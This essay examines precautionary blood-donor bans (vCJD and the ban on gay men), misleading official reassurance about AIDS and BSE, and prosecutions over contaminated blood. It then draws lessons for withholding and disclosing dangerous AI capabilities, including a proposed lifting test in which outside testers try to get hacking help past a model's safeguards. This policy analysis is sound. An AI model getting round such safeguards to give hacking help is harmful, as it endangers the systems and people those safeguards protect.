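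Australia has published enough figures to try this. *Low risk of variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease transmission from blood transfusions* (2023), a viewpoint in the New Zealand Medical Journal, reports that the Australian ban excluded 50,100 donations a year. It also cites an estimate that potentially infected donors gave 1.15 donations a year, with a range of 0.02 to 31.1. The best available figure for *t* is about 6%, from the four infections among 67 British recipients. The table assumes that the ban caught every infected donation and that each donation went to one patient.

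| Estimate | Infected donations a year | Infections averted | Donations lost per infection averted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.02 | One in about 840 years | 42 million |
| Middle | 1.15 | One in about 15 years | 730,000 |
| High | 31.1 | About two a year | 27,000 |

On the middle estimate, the ban did more harm than good if it caused more than one patient death for every 730,000 donations it excluded. No one seems to have measured how many deaths a missing donation causes. The number is probably very low when a blood service can find other donors, but it could be much higher during a shortage.

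If the service can replace the donations, the cost is mostly financial. At the $100 per donation assumed earlier for surrogate tests, preventing one infection would cost $2.7 million on the high estimate and $73 million on the middle one. Many rich countries would pay $2.7 million to prevent a death, but few would pay $73 million.

If 500 in a million donations were infected, the surrogate test that American blood banks rejected in the 1980s would have led them to discard about 167 sound donations for each infected one it caught. By the middle estimate, Australia lost more than 4,000 times as many donations to its vCJD ban for each infection averted.

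By 2022 there was little reason left to keep the ban. Researchers quoted in UNSW's *Evidence shows virtually zero risk of 'mad cow' from blood donations in Australia* (2022) put the risk of infection from a transfusion at about one in 1.4 billion. If Australians receive about three million transfusions a year, that is one infection in nearly 500 years. Researchers in the same programme expected ending the ban to bring in about 58,000 more donations a year, so keeping it would have meant losing almost 30 million donations for each infection averted.

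### Three limits on precaution

In *The Precautionary Principle and the Tolerability of Blood Transfusion Risks*, the Dutch researchers Kramer, Zaaijer and Verweij accept that precaution has a place in blood safety but argue that anyone who applies it must respect three constraints. Their examples of very low tolerance for risk are expensive blood tests and the rejection of gay men as donors.

The first is consistency, which means that the precautionary principle cannot demand a measure that it would also forbid because of the harm the measure might do. A regulator can bar donors without proof that blood transmits vCJD, but somebody could object, also without proof, that the ban might cause a fatal shortage. If the regulator counts only the first possibility, the regulator has chosen which danger matters, and the principle has not justified that choice. Britain faced a version of this problem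 when it replaced its own plasma with American plasma, which had earlier infected many British patients with HIV. By 1998 the manufacturers had tests and heat treatment for the viruses they knew about. They could not rule out an unknown one, but Britain already had a specific reason to worry about vCJD in its own plasma.

The second constraint, avoiding counterproductivity, rules out precautions that do more harm than they prevent. On the middle Australian estimate, the ban would fail this test only during a serious shortage. By 2022, it would have failed if a lack of blood killed even one patient for every 30 million missing donations.

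Some hospital precautions in Britain did more obvious harm. Hospitals had to quarantine instruments used on people at increased risk of vCJD, and some were unwilling to operate because they would have had to buy replacements. One man with liver cancer caused by hepatitis C could not get an endoscopy for this reason, and his family paid thousands of pounds to have it done. This happened even though official guidance said that care should not suffer. Roberts and colleagues suggest reviewing the use of disposable instruments for tonsillectomies, since reusable ones may have been safer for the patient.

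Proportionality, the third constraint, forbids a precaution when an adequate alternative would do less harm. The American ban on blood donors who had lived in most of Europe failed this test once the FDA could estimate its effect. Britain, Ireland and France accounted for 95% of the risk, and by 2020 American blood centres were filtering about 95% of red cells. In the FDA's model, barring only donors who had lived in those three countries kept blood about as safe as the wider ban did.

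Kramer and colleagues also think regulators should count social and economic burdens as well as harm to health. This matters for donor bans, since a ban can insult people or shut them out of something they value even when patients have enough blood. Counting these burdens makes the calculation less precise. Someone who believes stigma should never weigh against a patient's life will reject the argument, although blood services have often accepted tiny risks to avoid burdens much smaller than stigma.

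### Why the bans lasted two decades

In 2019 Ireland lifted its ban on blood donation by people who had lived in Britain. In April 2020 the US allowed people who had lived in most of Europe, or on American bases there, to give blood again, and it dropped its remaining geographic bans in May 2022. Australia followed that July. Canada's change let thousands of potential donors book appointments from 4 December 2023 (Canadian Blood Services, 2024). Britain allowed its own plasma to be used in immunoglobulins in 2021 and in albumin in 2023.

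Some of the delay was justified. In 2010 regulators could not dismiss the possibility of a second wave, because people without the gene variant found in nearly all the patients might have taken decades longer to fall ill. In 2016 a British man with a different variant died of vCJD, as would have happened at the start of a second wave. But each year without a second wave made one less likely.

The rest of the delay was avoidable. The American rules deferred donors "indefinitely" and had no review date. The FDA told donors in its questions and answers that scientific advances might let them give blood again, but didn't say when anyone would check for such advances. Its expert committee on these diseases met less and less often, and the FDA closed it in 2016. Researchers published the model behind the 2020 decision in 2017, about three years before the change.

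Britain kept a group of advisers on the subject and did revise some rules. In 2011 the advisers noted that their models, which relied on worst-case assumptions, had predicted more infections than doctors were seeing. In 2013 the authorities stopped treating patients who had received plasma products only in the 1980s as a special risk.

Nobody funded the large study that might have settled the question sooner. In 2011 Collinge's team reported a prototype blood test that would probably detect three out of four vCJD cases. To show whether it could screen donors, researchers needed to test 20,000 to 50,000 people in Britain and as many in the US. Companies would not invest without a likely market, and the Medical Research Council did not fund the study. In 2014 a House of Commons committee recommended carrying out a large study within a year, but it had not happened when Langstaff reported ten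 years later.

The FDA's 2020 model compared countries but did not estimate how many Americans would catch vCJD from blood. The FDA's *Recommendations to Reduce the Possible Risk of Transmission of Creutzfeldt-Jakob Disease* (2022) relied mainly on two British assessments published in 2021. One found that ending Britain's special precautions for transfused plasma might cause one or two extra cases in 50 years. If that risk was acceptable in Britain, the country most affected by vCJD, it was hard to defend barring Americans from giving blood because they had once lived there.

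The FDA also used the fact that none of the 4.4 million people on the bases had developed vCJD, but this is weak evidence that the risk was lower than it had assumed. Britain had about three cases per million people, and the FDA's assumption about beef on the bases put people there at 35% of the British risk. If they had all run that risk for the whole period, the FDA would have expected four or five cases. Most of them stayed for a few years at most, so it should have expected fewer than one. The absence of cases is therefore consistent with the FDA's assumption, and shows only that the risk was small even if that assumption was right.

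Few people had both a reason to ask for the bans to be lifted and the power to lift them. A barred donor loses very little, and a patient whose operation is postponed rarely knows that a ban was partly responsible. But a regulator who lifts a ban can expect blame for any infection that follows. Blood centres did have a reason to want change, and the pandemic made it urgent. When the FDA ended the last bans, America's Blood Centers, which represents community blood centres, welcomed the decision as good news "at a critical time".

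Lifeblood's *Removal of UK-donor deferral for variant Creutzfeldt–Jakob disease* reports a large gain in donations in Australia after the deferral ended. In Canada, Canadian Blood Services' *Surveillance Report* lists over 13,000 returning donors who had been turned away, and about 8,000 new donors who gave blood because of the change.

A 2022 survey by the European Blood Alliance (2023) found that 14 countries still permanently barred people from giving blood if they had had a transfusion since the BSE outbreak, though seven of them barred only those transfused in places with a vCJD risk. Rontard and colleagues warn against judging the danger by case counts alone, because surveys of stored tissue may have missed some carriers. That is a reason to keep filtering blood and looking for cases, but probably not to bring back the bans, since they also found that few animals were infectious enough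 to pass on vCJD.

### The ban on gay and bisexual donors

The ban on gay and bisexual men lasted even longer. In 1985 the FDA told blood centres to permanently turn away any man who had had sex with another man since 1977. HIV was then far more common among gay men, and the new antibody test could miss infections for weeks. By about 2000, blood banks were also testing for the virus's genetic material, which detects most infections within about ten days, but the lifetime ban remained until December 2015.

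For much of that time, a man who had had sex with another man once in 1978 could never give blood, while a woman who had had sex with a man she knew to have HIV could give blood after a year. A regulator cannot defend both rules as caution.

In 2015 the FDA eased the ban to let men donate after one year without sex with another man, and in April 2020, when it also relaxed the vCJD rules, it cut the wait to three months. In 2023 it moved to individual assessment. Blood centres now ask every donor the same questions about recent partners and sexual practices, and turn away people whose answers suggest a higher risk. England, Scotland and Wales went through similar stages in 2011, 2017 and 2021. Canada moved to individual assessment in 2022, after reducing its waiting period three times.

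Gay organisations had been asking for change for decades, while people barred because of vCJD had no comparable movement behind them. But campaigning did not end the ban quickly. Officials wanted evidence that each change was safe, and moving in stages let them check whether infections among donors rose before going further. They also waited years between stages.

Assessing donors individually meets Kramer and colleagues' test of proportionality better than the lifetime ban on gay men did, because it protects patients while excluding fewer people. Blood services had no such alternative for vCJD, since nobody could test donors for it and a question about eating beef would have excluded almost everyone who had been to Britain. The ban on gay men was therefore harder to defend by 2005 than the vCJD rules were.

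### What holding back an AI model costs

When an AI company holds back a model, the people who would have benefited from it are as hard to identify as the patients who went without blood. Some of the clearest examples of what they lose are in cybersecurity. Anthropic (October 2026) reported in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* that its model Claude had written security proofs for 123 open-source software libraries, in a project with the company Theorem. These proofs establish that certain kinds of failure cannot happen, and a computer can check them. Claude also found bugs in some of the libraries and fixed them before completing the proofs.

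Such proofs used to take people years. The one for seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. If each library had needed a twentieth of that effort, the whole set would have taken 123 person-years. The real saving may be smaller, because many of the new proofs cover less than the seL4 proof and some apply only to inputs up to a set size. Even so, delaying a model that can write these proofs leaves software open to attack for longer.

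But Anthropic and Theorem did this work themselves, so a company can withhold a model from the public and still use it for defence. It can also give early access to the people who maintain important software, much as the FDA let some barred donors keep giving plasma. Under either arrangement, fewer people can use the model, and the company decides whose software gets attention first. Withholding the model leaves some defensive work undone and prevents customers from using it for other things.

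The stricter requirements that OpenAI says are slowing its releases also disadvantage its customers. When the company shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, customers could still use GPT-6 Astra, and a newer model arrived in November. They therefore went without GPT-6.1 Astra's improvements over GPT-6 Astra for about two months. On METR's trend, time horizons grow by almost half in that time, so the loss is real but much smaller than the value of having the model at all. Customers would lose far more if a company held back every new model for a year.

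A break-even calculation for AI has the same form as the one for blood, though most of its inputs are guesses. Suppose, with invented figures, that releasing a model one month earlier would save defenders $100 million, and that criminals could use the model for an attack costing $10 billion. A month's delay is then worthwhile if it lowers the chance of the attack by more than one percentage point. If the benefits of earlier release were $1 billion a month, the reduction would have to be more than ten points. For a disaster that killed millions of people, a very small reduction would be enough to justify the delay.

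The delay must also lower the chance of an attack, which it can do if the company uses the time to improve its safeguards or software makers use it to fix the flaws that the model has found. If nobody uses the time, the company bears the losses from the delay and then faces nearly the same risk. The vCJD bans had this weakness because years passed without the study that could have shown whether donors were infectious.

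### A review date and a lifting test

Regulators could have avoided much of the delay over vCJD by deciding four things when they imposed the bans.

| | A ban on donors | A model withheld because of its hacking ability |
|---|---|---|
| When someone must review it | After two years, when the ban ends unless the regulator renews it and publishes its reasons | Every three months, with the model withheld until it passes the test |
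| What would end it | The highest credible estimate of infections averted falls below an agreed number for each million donations lost | Outside testers with an agreed budget cannot get serious hacking help past the safeguards, and makers of important software have had time to fix the flaws it found |
| Who gathers the evidence | The blood service, using money set aside when the ban begins | A government institute, with access the company must provide |
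| What would bring it back | A new infection through blood, or a rise in cases | Serious misuse, or a reliable way round the safeguards |

The numbers and dates are only suggestions. The default differs between the columns because the pressures differ. Nobody powerful wanted the donor bans lifted, so the bans needed to expire unless someone defended them. Customers, investors and competitors push an AI company every day to release its models, so the company should have to show that the test has been met. A law that halted AI development across an industry would be more like the donor bans, because officials would get the blame for ending it too soon. An expiry date would make them weigh its drawbacks again.

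Reasonable evidence that the risk has fallen below an agreed level should be enough to lift a precaution, without proof of safety. Blood services imposed the vCJD bans because of a theoretical risk, and the bans would never have ended if the services had waited for certainty that no donor carried vCJD. The level has to be set before the results come in, or a company can choose one that its model already meets.

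The evidence for lifting a precaution must also come from cases the precaution didn't cover. No Australian caught vCJD from blood while the ban was in force, but that is weak evidence of what would have happened without it. Researchers learned more from British patients who had received unfiltered blood, because those patients had been exposed to the risk. Similarly, the fact that an unreleased model has harmed nobody doesn't show that it is safe. Testers would need to attack it, and the company could then release it to a few hundred approved users before opening it to everyone.

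Some precautions are easier to restore than others if lifting them turns out to be a mistake. A blood service can bring back a donor ban within months, and a company that runs a model on its own servers can withdraw it in a day. It would make sense to lift a donor ban or release a model this way on fairly modest evidence and watch what happens. Publishing a model's weights cannot be undone, so it should require much stronger evidence.

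## Telling people about a risk that is not proved

Donors turned away because of vCJD knew the reason, but people who injected factor concentrate in 1983 learned much less about the danger they were in. British officials privately thought that blood products probably transmitted AIDS, while ministers told the public that nobody had proved it.

### "No conclusive proof"

The phrase "as yet no conclusive proof" first appears in a briefing that officials prepared for the Prime Minister in early May 1983, as part of a suggested public answer about whether American blood products had transmitted AIDS. The background note that came with this answer added that the evidence suggested transmission was likely.

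The Infected Blood Inquiry compared what officials wrote inside government with what ministers said outside it.

| 1983 | Inside government | In public |
|---|---|---|
| May | Diana Walford tells a minister that AIDS seems to spread like hepatitis B, including through contact with blood | Lord Trefgarne writes to an MP that there is no conclusive proof against American blood products |
| July | A paper for Lord Glenarthur describes "increasing evidence" that transfusions may transmit AIDS | Glenarthur tells Parliament there is no conclusive evidence |
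| Summer to 1 September | The draft leaflet for donors asks whether blood can transmit AIDS and answers "Almost certainly yes" | Kenneth Clarke repeats the phrase in the press release announcing the leaflet |
| October and November | Government advisers on dangerous germs receive a paper describing "strong circumstantial evidence" | Clarke tells Parliament there is no conclusive evidence against blood products |

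One exchange shows how the qualification disappeared. In July Baroness Masham asked Glenarthur about the danger from factor VIII. Walford wrote in a draft reply that there was no conclusive proof, "but the assumption is that such transmission may be possible". Six days later officials sent Glenarthur's office a version without those words, and he signed it. He told the inquiry that he did not know why someone had taken them out without going back to Walford, and that in retrospect this troubled him. In another letter that August he dropped the word "conclusive" as well, telling an MP that there was "as yet no proof".

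Newspapers printed Clarke's statement, and the *British Medical Journal* repeated it to doctors. In November *The Guardian* reported that two Bristol doctors thought it "highly probable" that a patient's treatment had given him AIDS. Steven Green, a DHSS official, asked Walford whether the department could keep using Clarke's wording, and Walford said it could. Clive Jenkins, a trade union leader, had already asked what ministers "would consider to be conclusive evidence" when nobody had yet identified the cause. Glenarthur conceded in reply that the circumstantial evidence was strong but maintained that this did not contradict the official line.

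In March 1984 *The Sunday Times* reported proof that a transfusion had given a hospital patient AIDS. Green noted the next day that the department had dropped the phrase some time earlier. Glenarthur could not remember anyone asking him about it. According to a later internal review, the department first acknowledged in a press release in December 1984 that the AIDS virus was in factor VIII.

### A true statement that misled people

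Clarke defended the phrase in his evidence to the inquiry. The Independent reported that he said he was not its "author" but had agreed with its use. The charity Patient Safety Learning quotes him as calling it "a perfectly accurate description of where medical opinion was at that time". Two officials who looked back at it in the late 1980s also thought it "strictly true", and one, Roger Moore, wrote that its purpose had been to reduce public anxiety. Langstaff accepted that it was "technically correct" but called it "indefensible", because it gave false reassurance and did not reflect what the department believed.

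Langstaff's argument is stronger. There was also no conclusive proof that concentrate was safe, and a minister who said only that would have been just as accurate but would have alarmed people. Most people who hear a minister stress the lack of proof will assume the minister has no good reason to think the danger is real. When the parent of a 14-year-old boy with haemophilia wrote to the MP Jerry Wiggin, Wiggin forwarded Glenarthur's reply, which contained the phrase, and hoped it would be reassuring.

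Clarke was partly right about medical opinion, since Bloom and other specialists were saying much the same. But the parent needed to know whether the next injection was likely to be dangerous, and the department had a view on that. Moore also wrote that the department had assumed in its policy decisions that an infection caused AIDS. If so, officials were basing policy on evidence they considered too weak to mention.

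### What patients could have chosen

Informed consent means that a patient agrees to a treatment after learning its risks and the alternatives. In 1983 the Council of Europe recommended that governments tell both doctors and people with haemophilia about the danger of AIDS and how to reduce it. Britain accepted the recommendation, but the official who summarised it for ministers left this advice out of the covering note.

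The DHSS did not find out what doctors were telling their patients, and the inquiry established that most patients heard little or nothing. Walford argued that the department did not normally give doctors clinical information, so "it wasn't a failure because it's not what we normally did". But in September 1982 the health secretary, Norman Fowler, had issued a public statement on the risks of whooping cough and the benefits of the vaccine. The department believed this campaign saved lives.

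Relying on specialists also left out some patients. In September 1983 Walford learned that concentrate from the batches given to the Bristol patient had also gone to hospitals without a haemophilia centre. Doctors there might have known very little about AIDS.

Patients could have acted on the information at once by asking for DDAVP or cryoprecipitate, stopping a child's preventive injections or postponing an operation. The government could have given them these choices without banning anything. Glenarthur agreed that the department could have produced a leaflet for patients, as it had for donors. Some patients would still have preferred the convenience of concentrate, so nobody can say how many infections a leaflet would have prevented.

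American patients relied heavily on the National Hemophilia Foundation, whose medical advisers issued what amounted to treatment guidelines when doctors had no other source of guidance. The Institute of Medicine committee found that neither the foundation nor doctors had fully disclosed the risks of concentrate or the ways to reduce them.

The foundation's financial ties to the plasma industry do not prove that money changed its advice. British specialists gave similar advice, and many of them sincerely believed in the product. But patients could not tell whether the foundation was reassuring them because of the evidence or because of its funding. The committee recommended an expert panel to tell patients and doctors about risks, alternatives and best practice.

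### The reasons for saying less

Officials feared causing panic and losing donors. Clarke told the inquiry he had wanted to avoid "some sort of mayhem that damaged the Transfusion Service". The best evidence on whether warnings would have had these effects is the response to the donor leaflet. When the DHSS asked transfusion directors about it in March 1984, they reported "little adverse comment", which fits the experience in Wessex. Langstaff concluded that panic was never a realistic prospect. However, the leaflet was mild and written for donors, so the reaction to it is only weak evidence of how patients would have taken the news that their medicine was probably contaminated.

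The more serious worry was that patients would refuse treatment they needed. An untreated bleed can kill, and Langstaff thought the department probably wanted to encourage people to keep accepting concentrate. There is little direct evidence on how many would have refused it. The Americans who asked for blood from relatives show that frightened patients change their behaviour, though they were looking for a safer source.

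The danger that patients might refuse treatment is a good reason to give them advice along with the warning. A doctor could have told them which bleeds always needed treatment and which products were probably safer. Patients who learned about AIDS from newspapers got the warning without the advice. Ministers' letters mentioned the anxiety that press reports had caused, so official silence was not keeping people calm.

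The Institute of Medicine committee's rule was "the greater the uncertainty, the greater the need for communication". The committee noted that many officials and doctors like to appear in command, and so say nothing when they are unsure. Uncertainty also makes it more important to inform patients because the right choice then depends on how much they fear infection and how much they value a normal life, which they know better than the doctor. When one treatment is clearly the best, a doctor who decides for the patient will usually choose what the patient would have chosen.

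The committee told officials to presume that candour would strengthen public confidence. But the 1976 swine flu alarm shows that warning people of a danger that never arrives can damage confidence, and the British handling of BSE is evidence that reassurance can damage it too.

### BSE and the campaign of reassurance

Before 1996 the British government took precautions in case BSE could infect people, but repeatedly told the public that beef was safe. The BSE Inquiry's *Findings and Conclusions* (2000) accepted that ministers had believed the risk was remote and so had not lied. But it found that the government had been preoccupied with preventing an alarmist over-reaction, and that its "campaign of reassurance was a mistake".

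As with AIDS, officials left out a qualification. Some statements that beef was safe did not explain that this depended on people following the precautions, so the public concluded that BSE could not infect humans. According to the BSE Inquiry, this was a significant reason people felt betrayed on 20 March 1996, when the government announced that BSE probably had infected humans. People also had less confidence in later official statements about risk.

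The government had not told the people enforcing the precautions that humans might be at risk. Someone who thinks a rule protects only cattle has less reason to follow it carefully, so the reassurance may have made beef less safe. Phillips also found that advisory committees had repeatedly softened their assessments, and The Independent quotes his advice not to do so "out of anxiety not to cause public alarm".

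The ministers who reassured people about beef were more sincere than the officials who drafted the AIDS line, since the ministers thought the danger was remote. Phillips's criticism still applies to them, because they could have said that the risk was probably small and that the precautions existed because nobody was sure.

### Telling patients they may be infected

Blood services later had to decide whether to tell individual patients that a past transfusion might have infected them. Once Britain began testing donors for hepatitis C in September 1991, it could identify infected donors and trace the people who had received their earlier donations. Patricia Hewitt, a transfusion doctor, told the Infected Blood Inquiry that testing identified most of the infected donors within a year. The national tracing programme did not start until April 1995.

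Doctors and officials argued that telling patients would only cause distress because there was no good treatment. Angela Robinson of the National Blood Authority feared putting "a blight on the lives of many people" for an uncertain benefit to a few. Some also worried that patients would sue. Some of these reasons had merit, but patients who were told could have drunk less alcohol, protected their families and been ready for new drugs.

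Elaine Turner caught hepatitis C from a transfusion after giving birth in 1989. She found out by phone after having another child in 1996. She was at home alone with the baby and immediately wondered whether she had infected the child. In England the programme found 669 infections from transfusions, 92% of them previously undiagnosed. By then 61% of the recipients staff had identified were dead. Many would have died anyway from the conditions that had put them in hospital, but staff would have found more of them alive if they had traced them sooner.

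The letters about vCJD were different because the people who received them could do almost nothing for themselves. There was no treatment and no practical test. Patients had to warn doctors and dentists, mainly to avoid infecting others through surgical instruments. Some of the 4,000 or so people with bleeding disorders who were told then had trouble getting care because hospitals did not want to replace their instruments.

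It was still right to tell them, because they could not help protect other patients without knowing, and many had already suffered from earlier secrecy about HIV. But they bore the burden of a precaution that mainly benefited others. The health service should have bought replacement instruments for hospitals before sending the letters, so that no hospital had a financial reason to refuse to treat them.

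### What AI developers disclose

When AI developers release a model, they usually publish a system card, which describes how they tested the model and what they found. The best disclosures are more candid than the DHSS was. When Anthropic applied its ASL-3 protections in 2025, it said it had not established that they were necessary. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced that its Astra model had reached the company's "critical" threshold for hacking, and that only trusted testers would at first have access to its strongest hacking abilities.

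Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public at the time. A warning like OpenAI's could worry regulators, but it could also persuade investors that the product is powerful. Plasma companies had no such reason to publicise the danger of concentrate. Admitting a mistake is therefore better evidence of candour than such a warning. OpenAI wrote in a report that it could have reacted sooner to prevent the Hugging Face break-in, according to the Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). It published that admission about six weeks after the attack, whereas officials did not review the "no conclusive proof" line until 1987.

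System cards have two weaknesses as warnings. They usually come out with the model, so the public may learn nothing about a model that a company uses only internally. They are also written largely for specialists, so a hospital manager may find plenty of test scores but no indication of what to do about them. A letter from more than 100 companies in August 2026 was more useful to such readers. The companies warned that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled cyberattacks, and singled out hospitals and water treatment plants (Axios, *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning*, 2026). Some of the signatories sell security products, but readers could see who was at risk and how long they had.

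### The cryptography statement

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced in a joint statement that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had found them separately while testing unreleased models, and had reported them to the US government. They named no algorithms, and said they would not publish their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries.

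The companies said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the US post-quantum standards, newer encryption designed to resist quantum computers. They urged everyone to move to those standards quickly. They also brought forward their own move, which had been several years away, to the first half of 2027.

The announcement came after a confusing week. On the Monday Anthropic had described a separate, theoretical attack on encryption designed for the quantum era, which independent cryptographers considered impractical. On the Wednesday the National Security Agency (NSA) told operators of national security systems to speed up their move. The same day, the NSA and two other government bodies stated that the discoveries did not present "an immediate and widespread threat". *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (Paoletto, 2026)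 reported that the NSA did not specify which systems were affected. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reported that even cybersecurity experts struggled to tell how serious the threat was. Bitcoin plunged. The vagueness and mixed messages probably caused some of that alarm, though investors might have sold after a clear warning too.

There is a good case for keeping methods for breaking encryption secret. A criminal or a foreign government could use them in an attack, whereas nobody in 1983 could have used the knowledge that blood transmitted AIDS to attack anyone. Patients in 1983 also needed the information that officials kept from them, but system owners can protect themselves without knowing the methods, by adopting the post-quantum standards.

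Anthropic does publish this kind of research when the danger is low. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) describes an attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and another on a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use.

The decision not to name the algorithms is more debatable. An organisation that cannot replace everything at once would like to know what to replace first. But naming an algorithm would show attackers where to look, and capable AI models could make the hint valuable. Keeping the names secret for some months seems reasonable, provided someone privately tells the operators of the most important systems.

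Withholding the dates is harder to justify. The companies said they reported the weaknesses "promptly", but nobody outside them can check this without knowing when they found the weaknesses. Exact dates might help a rival work out which generation of models can make such discoveries, but that seems a small advantage. The contaminated blood inquiries could judge officials only because they could establish who knew what in which month. The companies could give the dates to an independent reviewer now and publish them later.

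The phrase "not an immediate threat" also needs more explanation. It could mean that the attacks take too much computing power to be practical, or that they would work but nobody else has found them. In the second case, people are safe only until another laboratory finds the attacks too, and the companies pointed out that American labs are not the only ones. The companies did not mention that someone could record encrypted messages now and read them later, which matters to anyone whose messages must stay secret for years.

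This part of the statement is the most like the 1983 line, because it may be true and still leave out what people most need to know. However, the DHSS gave patients no advice with its reassurance, whereas the companies told people to act and were hurrying to act themselves.

A company or government that withholds details of a danger can avoid the 1983 error by still telling people that the danger exists, how likely it thinks it is, and what they can do. It should also let someone independent see the withheld details, and set a date for publishing them or explaining why they must stay secret. Anthropic and OpenAI gave much of this warning but set no date. The US government has seen the findings, but it helped decide what to disclose, so it is not an independent check on that decision.

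### Consent when everyone is exposed

Unlike a patient who can refuse a medicine, people cannot opt out of the encryption that their bank and hospital use, or of attacks by people with access to a powerful AI model. The Institute of Medicine committee observed that people have difficulty accepting estimates of risks that are involuntary, uncertain, unfamiliar and potentially catastrophic. AI risks are often all four. It is reasonable to expect stronger justification for a risk that someone else has chosen for you, though companies may see the public's difficulty in accepting these estimates as a bias to overcome.

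Since a company cannot ask everyone, the public's consent has to come through legislatures and regulators. This is a reasonable substitute only if those bodies know what the company knows, can refuse, and answer to the people at risk. Glenarthur answered to Parliament in July 1983 and could have pressed for a different decision on imports, but nobody had shown him Galbraith's paper. In December 2026 American officials knew about the cryptographic weaknesses before the public did, but most of the people who use that cryptography have no vote in American elections.

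Some people also face much higher risks than the rest of the public, and they can still make their own choices if someone tells them. Clarke's press release addressed the whole country, and for most people the danger from a transfusion was small. The UK had only 4,000 to 6,000 people with bleeding disorders, according to the Infected Blood Inquiry, and haemophilia centres could have written to most of them. After a discovery like the one in cryptography, the equivalent would be to contact hospitals, utilities and people with long-lived secrets directly, and to give them more detail than would be safe to publish.

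## Holding people to account afterwards

Similar decisions about blood led to prison sentences in France and Japan, a $5,000 fine in Canada and no charges in Britain. The table gives the outcomes at trial.

| Where and when | Who | Accusation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| France, October 1992 | Michel Garretta, head of the national transfusion centre, and Jean-Pierre Allain, its research chief | Deception about the quality of a product | Four years in prison for Garretta; four for Allain, two of them suspended |
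| France, October 1992 | Jacques Roux, former head of public health, and Robert Netter, former head of the national health laboratory | Failing to help people in danger | Suspended four-year sentence for Roux; acquittal for Netter |
| France, March 1999 | Laurent Fabius, former prime minister, and two of his ministers | Manslaughter | Acquittal for Fabius and Georgina Dufoix; Edmond Hervé guilty, with no sentence |
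| Japan, February 2000 | Three former presidents of Green Cross | Professional negligence causing death | Two years, 18 months and 16 months in prison |
| Japan, March 2001 | Takeshi Abe, haemophilia specialist | Professional negligence causing death | Acquittal |
| Japan, September 2001 | Akihito Matsumura, health ministry official | Professional negligence causing two deaths | Guilty over one death, with a suspended sentence |
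| Canada, 2005 | Canadian Red Cross | Distributing contaminated blood | Guilty plea and $5,000 fine |
| Canada, October 2007 | Four former officials and executives, and the manufacturer Armour | Criminal negligence | Acquittal |
| UK, from 2002 | Doctors and officials | Complaints to the police and the medical regulator | No charges and no full disciplinary hearing |

### France

Garretta and Allain stood trial for fraud because their centre had kept distributing unheated concentrate in 1985. The charge carried a maximum of four years, according to Deseret News' *Ex-blood official gets 4 years in AIDS scandal* (1992). Families had wanted a poisoning charge. But Los Angeles Times' *French Convict 3 in Case of AIDS-Tainted Blood* (1992) reported that there had been no HIV test before 1985, so prosecutors could not show that a patient had been infected during the six months in question rather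 than earlier. To prove fraud, they only had to show that the managers knew of the defect and did not tell the patients.

The Paris appeal court also ruled out poisoning. It held in *La contamination d'hémophiles par le virus du SIDA* (1993) that the crime requires an intention to kill, which it could not infer in this case. Garretta served 30 months. Allain was by then a professor at Cambridge, according to The Independent's *Doctors jailed in HIV-blood trial*. In 1991 he had asked a British colleague why she did not start hepatitis C testing at once.

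Three judges and twelve members of parliament heard the ministers' trial, which concerned five people who had died after receiving contaminated blood or blood products. The Los Angeles Times' *Verdict in French AIDS Trial Leaves Many Outraged* reported that the court cleared Fabius of delaying HIV testing to help a French manufacturer, and found that he had sped up the decision. The court convicted Hervé, the health secretary, of failing to have untreated stocks destroyed and failing to arrange check-ups for people who had received transfusions. It imposed no sentence because of the long delay and because public feeling had deprived him of the presumption of innocence.

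Few people accepted the verdict. The Irish Times article *Verdicts on ministers in trial seen as rigged fan public outrage* described a court in which victims could not sue, the prosecutor often argued for the defence and one judge slept through afternoon sessions. Fabius may well have deserved his acquittal, but a court made up mostly of politicians was unlikely to convince the public of that.

In June 2003 France's highest court ended the remaining case, against 30 officials, doctors and political aides. *French Supreme Court Ends Tainted Blood Saga* (Casassus, 2003) reported that the court did so because nobody had proved that they intended harm or even knew the stocks were contaminated. It would be unjust to imprison people for what they did not know, but this standard also protects people who avoid finding out. Under it, the British subcommittee that never investigated the size of the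 shortage it feared would have faced little risk of conviction.

### Japan and Canada

Japanese prosecutors built their cases around two patients. One, who had haemophilia, caught HIV at Abe's hospital in May and June 1985. The court acquitted Abe because too little was known about HIV at the time for him to have clearly foreseen the result, according to The Japan Times' *Abe acquitted of negligence in HIV blood products scandal* (2001).

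The other patient had liver disease and received unheated concentrate in April 1986, three months after Green Cross began selling a heated version. Watts (2001) reported in *Japanese official found guilty in HIV-blood trial* that the court convicted Matsumura over this death because he had not ordered a recall, but cleared him over the 1985 infection. Both trial courts therefore treated 1985 as too early for a conviction, though Matsumura's did not excuse inaction in spring 1986. The Supreme Court of Japan settled the case against him in *2005 (A) 947* (2008).

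The Green Cross executives admitted negligence but asked for leniency because the ministry had never ordered them to recall the product. The Japan Times' *Sentences final for Green Cross pair in HIV fiasco* (2005) reported that the courts had held two of them responsible for the 1986 patient's death. So the ministry's inaction did not excuse the company, nor did the company's inaction excuse Matsumura, the ministry official. No other court dealt so clearly with shared responsibility.

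In Canada, police laid 32 charges after a five-year investigation. The Red Cross pleaded guilty to one offence, apologised and gave $1.5 million to the University of Ottawa for scholarships and research, according to The Canadian Encyclopedia. In 2007, Justice Mary Lou Benotto acquitted Roger Perrault, who had run the Red Cross blood programme, and two former federal regulators. She also acquitted Michael Rodell, the Armour vice-president who in 1983 had told the FDA's advisers what four infected donors could do. She not only found the case unproved but also called the defendants' conduct reasonable and professional.

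Krever had concluded that precautions would have spared hundreds of people from HIV. His finding is compatible with Benotto's, because criminal negligence means behaving far worse than a reasonable person would, whereas an inquiry examines whether better decisions were available. It is hard to convict one person of criminal negligence when most of their profession made the same mistake.

### What Britain lost by waiting

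The UK government did not agree to a UK-wide inquiry until July 2017, 34 years after the decision to keep importing American concentrate. Scotland had held its own inquiry under Lord Penrose. It reported in 2015, and many campaigners called it a whitewash.

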